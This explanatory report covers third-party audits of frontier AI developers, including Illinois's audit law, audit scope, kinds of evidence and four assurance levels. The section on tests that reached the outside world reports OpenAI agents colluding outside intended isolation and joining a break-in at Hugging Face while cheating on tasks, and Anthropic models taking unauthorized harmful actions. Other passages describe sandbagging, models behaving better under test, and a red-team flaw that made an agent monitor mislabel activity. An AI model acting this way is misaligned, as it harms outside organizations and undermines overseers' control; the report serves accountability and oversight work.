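# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers: designing the audit, certifying compliance, building an auditing profession and coping with differing state rules

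## What a frontier AI audit is and which laws call for one

A frontier AI audit is a check by an outside party on a company that develops the most capable AI models. The auditor compares what the company claims or does with written requirements, called criteria, and signs a conclusion. The criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard, or the company's own safety plan. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state with a law that requires these audits, and the requirement begins in 2028.

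In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed proposal for such audits. They want an auditor to verify a developer's safety and security claims and examine its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their definition requires access to non-public information for both tasks. Most current outside assessments of AI don't meet this requirement because they use only public documents and products.

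### One promise and four ways to check it

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model, before release, for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Over the next year, the developer releases four models. Four parties might then each check something different.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, staff at a testing laboratory might ask a model about acquiring and growing a dangerous pathogen, then have biologists grade the answers. They could also have one group of novices attempt some of the planning with the model while another group uses only a search engine. An evaluation measures one model under particular conditions, and the laboratory can run it without knowing what the developer promised.

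The developer's internal auditors are employees from outside the safety team who check whether that team really ran its tests. They report to senior managers or the board. They can see nearly everything, but outsiders rarely learn what they find and have some reason to discount it, because the auditors work for the company selling the product.

An external auditor checks the promise by obtaining a list of the models released that year, checking that the list is complete, and looking for a test record for each model. The auditor also checks whether each test came before the release and whether anybody with the power to delay the release read the result. If three models have records and a fourth has none, the auditor has to report a departure from the criteria, even if the fourth model turns out to be harmless.

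A certification body checks whether the developer qualifies for a certificate, a short signed statement that a named company met named criteria over a stated period. The body may carry out the audit itself or rely on someone else's. Certification gives the developer a status that a customer or regulator can use without reading the audit report.

These checks can produce opposite results for the same company. Suppose the developer tested all four models, found that one gave alarming help, and released it anyway. The laboratory would report that the model was dangerous. If the promise was only to test, the auditor would have to report that the developer had kept its promise. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Scott Wisor making a similar complaint about the Illinois law. Wisor is policy director of Secure AI, an advocacy group that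 helped shape the bill. He said a company could do everything in its safety plan, and have the outside checker confirm it, and the model could still be risky to have in the world.

Writers on AI audits use "evaluation" in different senses. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyzes AI models, systems or the organizations that run them, so every audit includes evaluation. Wisor calls the Illinois auditor "the evaluator". In a narrower usage, an evaluation is a test of a model and at most one piece of evidence in an audit. This usage is closer to the wording of the Illinois statute, which has separate provisions for the "third-party evaluators" who help to assess a model's risks and the third party who performs the yearly audit.

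### Why publication is not enough

A published safety plan is hard for outsiders to check. In the example, they can see that the developer promised a test and that the document accompanying a new model mentions one. They usually cannot tell what the exact test conditions were, whether the result would hold under other conditions, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. Brundage and colleagues identify all three as gaps in what developers now disclose.

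Requiring developers to publish more would help, but only up to a point. A full record of a biological weapons test would include the questions, the model's most useful answers and an account of which steps toward a weapon are hardest, which is too dangerous to make public. Developers already withhold the details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for this reason. A precise description of a safeguard can also help people break it, and training methods are commercial secrets. Some models may never be released, because a developer can use a system internally without selling it, and outsiders then have no product to test.

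An audit gets around this difficulty by letting one party see the confidential material under agreed restrictions and publish only a conclusion. Financial auditors and the firms that test computer systems for weaknesses already work this way. People who rely on the conclusion must then trust the auditor instead of the developer, so the auditor has to be both competent and independent.

Incentives are another, simpler reason for third-party audits. A company that judges its own model too dangerous to release gives up revenue and lets a competitor get ahead. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure a safety team to narrow its work or sign off early.

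As evidence that outside scrutiny helps, the same paper cites tests that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, ran on models before release. They found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This supports evaluations, but no developer has yet gone through a yearly audit under a frontier AI statute, so the case for such audits relies on analogy with accounting, product testing and food safety. Several of the paper's authors also work at organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that already assess models for developers and could expect more work if audits became normal. The paper acknowledges that auditing is worth little without meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them.

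### Whom the Illinois law covers, and for what

Four definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) limit the law to a small class of companies and a small class of dangers.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations. Performing that many operations would take less than twelve days on 100,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run, so a model that starts just below the threshold can cross it as the developer improves it.

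Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the law was new, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's July note to clients that cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Computing power is convenient to use because a developer can count it, but it measures danger only indirectly, and the threshold is fixed. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, as everything no more than a year behind the best systems, because they argue that capability bears more directly on risk. Their definition could include an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which the statute leaves out, and would eventually drop an old, inefficient model above that threshold, which the statute continues to cover.

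A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI. Only these large developers must have a safety framework and an audit. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

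Catastrophic risk is the danger that the framework has to deal with. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
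- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, however much harm it does in total. It also excludes a model that only repeats what anyone can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless that other source is itself an AI model of this kind. The second exclusion matters for the biological weapons test, because comparing novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine is one way to find out whether the model adds anything to what is already public.

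The frontier AI framework is the document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds at which the developer will treat a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it will then apply, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds, but from January 1, 2028 it must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help with biological weapons, that promise becomes a legal obligation, and the yearly audit covers compliance with it.

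### The laws so far

State legislators have taken up the idea of a compulsory audit, dropped it and taken it up again within about two years.

| Measure | What happened | Does it require an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | It would have, every year from 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026; the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No |
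| SB 315, Illinois | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; it takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Yes, every year from January 1, 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026 | No; they concern who may audit AI |

SB 1047 would have required both an audit and a yearly statement of compliance from the developer. California's later bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, kept the duty to publish a safety framework but dropped the outside audit. SB 53 became the model for the other state laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California act and the amended New York act, and its most notable addition is the mandatory audit.

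New York was nearly the first to require such an audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state initially passed a similar requirement in the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Governor Hochul gave a different reason for reopening the bill as a whole. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows why the audit requirement in particular was removed.

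Sources disagree on whether New York requires an audit. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one, in which no section heading mentions audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, also call Illinois unique in requiring an independent audit. Dougherty's report that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law does not fit the amended text.

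Other states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the three enacted laws and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. That consensus does not yet extend to having anyone verify them. California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors and provide for the state to designate some of them as independent verification organizations but, unlike Illinois's law, do not require developers to hire one.

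### Who backed the Illinois law

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to the official history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All five opponents were Republicans, but other Republicans co-sponsored the bill in both chambers. The chief sponsors were Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech.

The audit was the contentious part of the Illinois bill. A May news report, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, says Republican senator John Curran objected in committee that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as the auditor. Anthropic, Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans had asked for changes. Amendments then clarified who may perform an audit, what it should include and how the auditor must protect confidential material,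 and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran signed on as a co-sponsor on May 27.

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, was not satisfied. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. This serious objection resembles the condition that Brundage and colleagues attach to their proposal. The amendments dealt with the auditor's competence but did not supply the missing standards.

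OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the law is most likely to bind, both supported it, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the rest of the technology lobby as fiercely opposed. Levi and colleagues note that the law passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer names independent audits as one of the core elements that states should adopt, along with published risk assessments and the reporting of serious incidents (Lehane, 2026). The statement is at least as much about uniformity as about audits. Lehane wants states to pass laws that mirror one another and so create a national standard, warns against additions that would produce a patchwork, and would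 leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A developer can hold this position sincerely and also find it convenient, since an audit of this kind measures the company largely against a framework that it wrote.

The bill's narrowness probably also helped it with legislators. Shortly before it became law, the law firm Akerman called it "intentionally modest". It covers risks that few people would argue against regulating, such as AI assistance with a weapon of mass destruction, and it requires companies to disclose their safety policies and have a third party check that they follow them.

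## Deciding what the auditor must check

An auditor can only report failures against the criteria, so whoever writes the criteria decides which failures an audit can find. The Illinois law concentrates on whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but researchers and advocates have proposed broader audits. Their proposals involve four questions:

- Compliance: did the developer do what its framework promised?
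- Adequacy: does the framework meet a standard that somebody else wrote?
- Model safety: is a particular model safe enough to use or release?
- Organization: does the whole company manage its risks well, including the risks of models that only its own staff use and the security of its computers?

One audit can cover several of these questions, but they need different evidence and different skills.

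### Compliance with the developer's own framework

To check compliance, the auditor lists every commitment in the framework and looks for evidence that the developer kept it. In the earlier biological weapons example, this reveals any model that the developer tested late or not at all. It also reveals safeguards that the developer announced but never switched on, and release decisions by people who had no authority to make them. It does not reveal dangers that the framework leaves out or commitments that are too weak.

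Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, which are binding under California law, when it released a new coding model. OpenAI's chief executive had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check which safeguards were running on release day and whether the framework required them.

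In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) work out how such a check could be organized. They call it a review rather than an audit because they mean something a company commissions voluntarily, and because an audit usually implies a more formal process and higher assurance. When they wrote, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to outside compliance reviews.

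The main expected benefit of an outside review is that companies will keep more of their promises. Research on other kinds of audit suggests that people do better work when they expect to be audited, and employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review also gives governments, customers and rival developers a reason to believe what the company says. Rivals matter because some companies judge acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released. The company's board and employees on other projects also learn things they otherwise wouldn't.

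Reviews also create problems. A reviewer who studies a company's security arrangements could leak or exploit them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's data. Reviews also take money and staff time, and because part of this expense is fixed, it is a heavier burden for small companies. The reviewer may also reach the wrong conclusion. A reviewer that wants to keep a large client has a reason to pass it, and an unjustified bad finding brings a company unfair publicity.

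Employees may hold back too, because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain financially from a launch. The paper's remedies, mostly taken from ordinary auditing, are recording which files the reviewer opens, interviewing staff anonymously, and choosing a reviewer who sells the company nothing else.

Homewood and colleagues then compare designs for a review by asking six practical questions and grouping the answers into three packages. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

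| Design choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
| What they examine | Organization charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures, with staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| How they judge | By the framework's own wording | By a short list of specific controls | By a detailed list of controls |
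| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; government bodies, large customers and industry bodies get a summary | A summary; the same bodies get detailed results |
| Effect on development and release | None | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

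A control is a specific practice that an auditor can check for. Suppose a developer promises that its safety case, the argument for why a model is safe, will stay accurate after release. That promise is hard to check directly, but the developer could turn it into controls, such as assigning two named employees to watch over the safety case, having staff review the threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random sample of the controls.

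Reviewers could instead grade each process on a five-level maturity scale, from improvised to continuously improved. Homewood and colleagues leave this method out of all three packages because compliance needs only one passing level, whereas the scale would require a company to define several.

The choices depend on one another. AI specialists add little if they only read organization charts, and a detailed list of controls is useless to a reviewer who cannot see how staff work. Homewood and colleagues think the first two packages are within reach of leading developers, but acknowledge that organization charts and board minutes give only limited assurance that a developer actually complies. A legislature that requires a "compliance audit" without defining it could get something close to the minimalist version.

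Compliance is an attractive criterion because the auditor works from a fixed text and does not have to decide how much risk society should accept. Companies also have less reason to object to a standard they wrote themselves.

### Adequacy against an outside standard

An adequacy audit examines the plan itself. In the biological weapons example, the auditor would ask whether testing before public release is early enough if employees start using the model months earlier. They would also ask whether the threshold for stopping a release is low enough to matter and whether the promised safeguards match the danger. This catches a framework that omits a serious risk or sets a threshold so high that no model will ever reach it.

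An adequacy audit alone does not catch a developer that has a good plan but doesn't follow it. It also depends on whether the people who wrote the outside standard thought of the right dangers.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats compliance and adequacy as separate jobs. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help check compliance, which it regards as a technical question. It would let only the government decide adequacy, because that judgment shapes the next set of rules.

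### Safety of a particular model

The public probably cares most about whether the model is dangerous. An auditor can test the model directly, or examine the developer's tests, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, this kind of audit would catch the dangerous model that the developer tested as promised and then released.

To reach such a conclusion, the auditor needs an agreed limit on risk and tests that predict how the model will behave in use. Neither exists for most of the dangers in question. In an assessment of its own models published in September 2026, Anthropic says that designing representative tests for misbehavior is an open research problem. It also warns that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it.

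An auditor also learns little about a company by testing its model. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about a whole system drawn from examining one part in isolation. For example, the version of a model that customers use might refuse every dangerous request while the developer's engineers work with a copy that has no safeguards. ARI wants federal examiners to both test models and inspect companies, because a test can reveal that a developer did nothing after its model crossed a threshold, and an inspection can reveal that nobody ran the test.

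### The whole organization

Brundage and colleagues propose the broadest scope. They argue that risk comes from a company's digital systems, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Their auditor would look at all three and cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behavior, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal;
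- poor information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data;
- harm that emerges from widespread use, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

For each kind of risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of using the ones the company prefers. This scope includes compliance and much of adequacy. It is far wider than the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law, which do not include addiction.

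In the biological weapons example, the auditor would ask who could postpone the release and whether the sales team pressured that person, how many employees used the model before anyone tested it, and whether an intruder could copy the model and remove its safeguards. A compliance auditor would ask each of these questions only if the framework contained a promise on that subject.

A broader audit is more expensive, and its conclusion is harder to defend. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a test took place, but they could disagree about whether a company's safety culture is healthy. The trade group TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments therefore applies more strongly to a broad audit than to a compliance check. Brundage and colleagues reduce the burden by letting individual audits concentrate on particular areas, as long as the audits together cover the company. They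 also propose assurance levels and expect a fuller view of the organization only as the level rises.

Homewood and Brundage each worked on both papers, so the papers don't come from opposing sides. The 2025 paper covers one job that a company could commission soon, and the 2026 paper presents a deliberately ambitious long-term plan that includes that job.

### Whether a vague plan is easier to pass

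Critics can argue that compliance audits give developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, because each precise promise gives the auditor another chance to find a failure. The state laws make frameworks binding, so each precise promise also carries legal risk, and a cautious company lawyer might well advise replacing numerical commitments with vague ones.

A vague clause might read, "We will carry out appropriate testing for biological risk before deploying a new model and apply safeguards where warranted."

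The specific one reads: "Before customers or staff can use a new model, 40 people with no training in biology will attempt a fixed set of planning tasks, 20 with the model and 20 with a search engine. If the first group's average score is more than 10 percent higher, the head of safety will hold the model back until it refuses at least 95 percent of a fixed list of dangerous requests."

Suppose an employee spends an afternoon asking a new model about pathogens, finds two answers worrying and adds a filter that nobody tests. The developer releases the model the next day.

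Under the vague clause, the auditor would struggle to report a departure, because the developer did run tests and apply a safeguard, and it can argue that both were appropriate. At most, the auditor could write that the clause is too unclear to judge compliance. If another company did the same under the specific clause, the auditor would have to report the serious finding that the company never made the comparison and so could not know whether it was allowed to release its model.

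The result can be even more unfair if a careful developer with the specific clause does everything it promised, except that two participants fall ill and only 38 finish. The auditor must then decide whether this departure is large enough to matter to a reader of the report. The careless developer has no such departure to explain, because its clause is vague.

Real frameworks have contained vague language. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic commitment that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. An auditor could not fail the company for skipping this step, because it only said it might take it. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues worry that reviews of such commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

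They suggest two changes that leave the developer in charge of its plan. Companies could replace optional wording with if-then commitments, which name the event that triggers an action. Reviewers could also be required to list every commitment that was too vague to check. In the example, the careless developer's report would then state that its only promise about biological weapons could not be checked, which a customer or journalist would understand. This reform is good and takes little effort, but it works only if somebody reads the list and the company cares that they do. The list of controls needs similar attention, because Homewood and colleagues would let the company, or a firm it hires, write them.

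ARI proposes that a federal regulator, instead of the developer, set the minimum standards every framework must meet in five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation; and models acting outside human control. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to state thresholds for action in terms of model behavior or test results, so the vague clause, which has no threshold, would fail. Finally, the framework would have to specify when the developer will notify federal authorities and under what conditions it will stop development or release.

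The regulator would revise these standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, government analysis and independent research. It could change technical requirements as the science improved, but it could not lower the margin of safety. If a developer proved that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator might require it of every developer. ARI sees this as a way to raise the minimum standard, though it might also tempt a developer to keep quiet about a safeguard that its competitors don't want to pay for or that it doesn't want to be required to keep.

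Even with a minimum standard, the regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, such as whether a 10 percent improvement by novices is tolerable. It would also need the expertise to defend its decision to a company that knows the model better.

The argument for starting with procedure is that an auditor can establish today whether a company ran a test, who saw the result and what they did next, but cannot measure a model against a safety limit that nobody has agreed on. Compliance audits would also train auditors and show which commitments affect behavior, which the writers of a standard will need to know. ARI itself would use the combined findings of its examinations to inform later standards, but it objects that, until a standard exists, safety depends on promises that developers write and can rewrite.

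Both sides have a point, but a legislature can address vague thresholds before there is agreement on how much risk is acceptable. It could require developers to state every threshold in a framework as a test result and name the person who must act on it, while letting them choose the number for now. Outsiders could then at least see a weak number and compare it with those other companies chose.

### A hard case: tests that reached the outside world

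In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered other organizations' real computer systems. These incidents are a useful check on the choice of audit criteria because the harm occurred during safety testing, before the developers had to decide whether to release the models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents (copies of models working through long tasks on their own) found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

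Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an error in an environment built by an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

A compliance audit would have helped only if the developer's framework had promised to run its tests of models' hacking ability in isolation. If the framework had promised only to run the tests before release, the auditor would have found them on file and reported no problem. Even with a promise of isolation, the auditor could have found the weakness only by trying the connection, not by reading a document that described the environment as closed. In Anthropic's case, the auditor would also have had to check whether the partner that built the environment had isolated it.

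An adequacy audit could have exposed a missing promise about isolation, if the outside standard required one. A standard could plausibly do so, because isolating dangerous software is ordinary practice in computer security. The AI field also had warnings of its own. The Decoder reported in July that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major developers. Since its own incidents, Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

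Testing the models did not give enough warning. Anthropic writes that its pre-release work "did not anticipate" the incidents, because it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic later built one, the model behind the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. These rates are probably inflated, since the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. They do suggest that testing this scenario earlier could have revealed the tendency, though no test of the model's character would have revealed the open connection.

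An audit of the whole organization had the best chance. Its auditor would have asked who checks that test environments are closed, what happens when an alarm goes off and whether anyone removes impossible tasks. At OpenAI, there were problems to find. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, notes that by OpenAI's account agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

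According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California argues in its lawsuit that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The repairs OpenAI and Anthropic have made are mostly organizational. OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Anthropic described its first three incidents as a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot.

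Even this kind of audit could have missed the problem. An auditor who finished in April would have seen none of the signs that began in May. The OpenAI agents communicated through a shared internal service that, as METR understands it, was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. An auditor who checked only the internet connection might have approved the setup.

Anthropic's most consequential decision might also have looked reasonable at the time. It trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that teach a model to accept failure and respect limits, because employees preferred the version without them and weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Anthropic's alignment tests showed only a small decline, within the range of earlier variation. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake.

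In another case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorized actions. Isolation was not the issue, and an auditor of Anthropic's own premises would have found nothing wrong with the connection. Only a test of how the model behaves on the open internet could have given warning.

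The investigation that followed the OpenAI attack was narrower than an audit of the organization. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit it to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, mostly over a single week in July. According to Greenblatt, the subjects left out included the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. An auditor who has to negotiate the scope with the developer may face the same limits. A law meant to prevent such incidents would therefore have to require the auditor to examine test environments, outside testing partners and the handling of alarms.

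## Deciding what evidence and access the auditor gets

An auditor's conclusion about the same criterion can be weak or strong, depending on what the auditor sees and does. For example, an auditor who tries to connect to the internet from a test environment learns more than one who reads that the environment is closed. Working in the developer's office helps only if the auditor learns something there that bears on the criteria, a distinction reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

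### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Take again the developer that promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and released four models in a year. Public documents show what the developer promised and what it says it did. The auditor needs these documents because they contain the audit criteria and sometimes contradict each other, but they cannot prove that any test took place. Brundage and colleagues note that the documents published with new models sometimes don't even name the outside testers.

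Interviews show how employees understand the procedure and who they believe can stop a release. They are also the quickest way to find out what other evidence to request. But an employee's statement that "we always run the test" is weak evidence that anyone ran it on a particular model, because people misremember and may want to protect their employer. Auditors learn more by asking several departments the same question, since the safety team and the product team may disagree about who decides whether to release a model.

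Internal records, such as test logs, release checklists and minutes, are usually better evidence than interviews because staff made them at the time for their own use. The dates in a log can show that a test ended two days after the release, even if staff remember it differently. But an employee can tick a box without doing the work, and the developer may hand over an incomplete set of records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. There can also be too many records to read. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said had significantly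 worse judgment than human researchers.

An auditor can also watch a procedure, such as staff running the biological test or holding the release meeting. This shows that staff know how to do it and that the written steps work in practice. People take more care when someone is watching, though. Unannounced visits, which Charnock and colleagues list as one option, reduce that problem, but a good performance in October is still weak evidence of how staff will handle a release in March.

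The auditor can repeat one of the developer's tests on the same version of the model to check that the reported result is real and that nobody picked the best of several attempts. But if the test was badly designed, repeating it will produce the same bad result. Some tests are also too expensive to repeat in full. For example, if 40 novices spent a week on planning tasks, the auditor might have new biologists grade the stored answers instead.

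Auditors who design their own tests can look for problems the developer never thought of. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel the agents' activity, making the monitor much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so the quality of the test depended on the internal information the auditor had.

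All of this evidence describes a moment or a period in the past, and a developer can later change a model's behavior without retraining it, by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Continuous monitoring uses automated checks to show whether the facts have stayed the same, for example whether customers are still using the model that the auditor examined. It misses changes in anything that isn't logged. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of checks by how quickly things change, with management and safety culture checked once or twice a year, decisions after each release or serious incident, and settings continuously.

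This ranking is more reliable for proving that something happened than for finding out why. An employee who tells the auditor that the sales team overruled a safety objection may provide more useful evidence than a year of logs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes how much confidence the auditor's work justifies, not how good the company's practices are, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

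| Level | Duration | Access to models and systems | Access to the organization | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions put to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning visible and safety filters on or off | Organization chart, written statements, a few private documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, every safeguard removable | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
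| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model, including training data, and detailed accounts of computing use | Any process or decision, and all relevant staff | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, and checks on the computer chips themselves | Several separately chosen audit teams with full access and short-notice inspections | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

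At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on one system, makes some attempts to break its safeguards and reads what the developer provides. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not abilities that take great skill to draw out or paperwork that doesn't match what people do. The auditor relies largely on what the company says, so it wouldn't discover a model that nobody mentioned. A typical conclusion, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

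Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2025) lists three forms of private evidence for that review: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique of it by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. An internal critique is especially useful because its writers know where the weak points are. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, gathered for METR's previous review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not consider an AAL-1 engagement thorough enough to call an audit.

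An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, compare release records with what staff say in interviews, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. These checks can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that nobody follows. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them. In the biological weapons example, an AAL-2 auditor could confirm that each known model had its test before release, but might miss a model that the company was determined to hide.

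Hiding a model becomes much harder at AAL-3. The auditor can examine anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. They also look for large undisclosed training runs by tracking how the company used its chips, which is called compute accounting. These measures should expose most concealment but could miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment itself. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

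AAL-4 is for a company or government that may be trying hard to cheat. Auditors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering, pay bounties to whistleblowers and arrive unannounced. Several teams would work separately, so that corrupting one would not be enough to evade the audit. Proposed uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion might succeed even against an AAL-4 audit.

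The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests, for example, defining the most advanced companies as those that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

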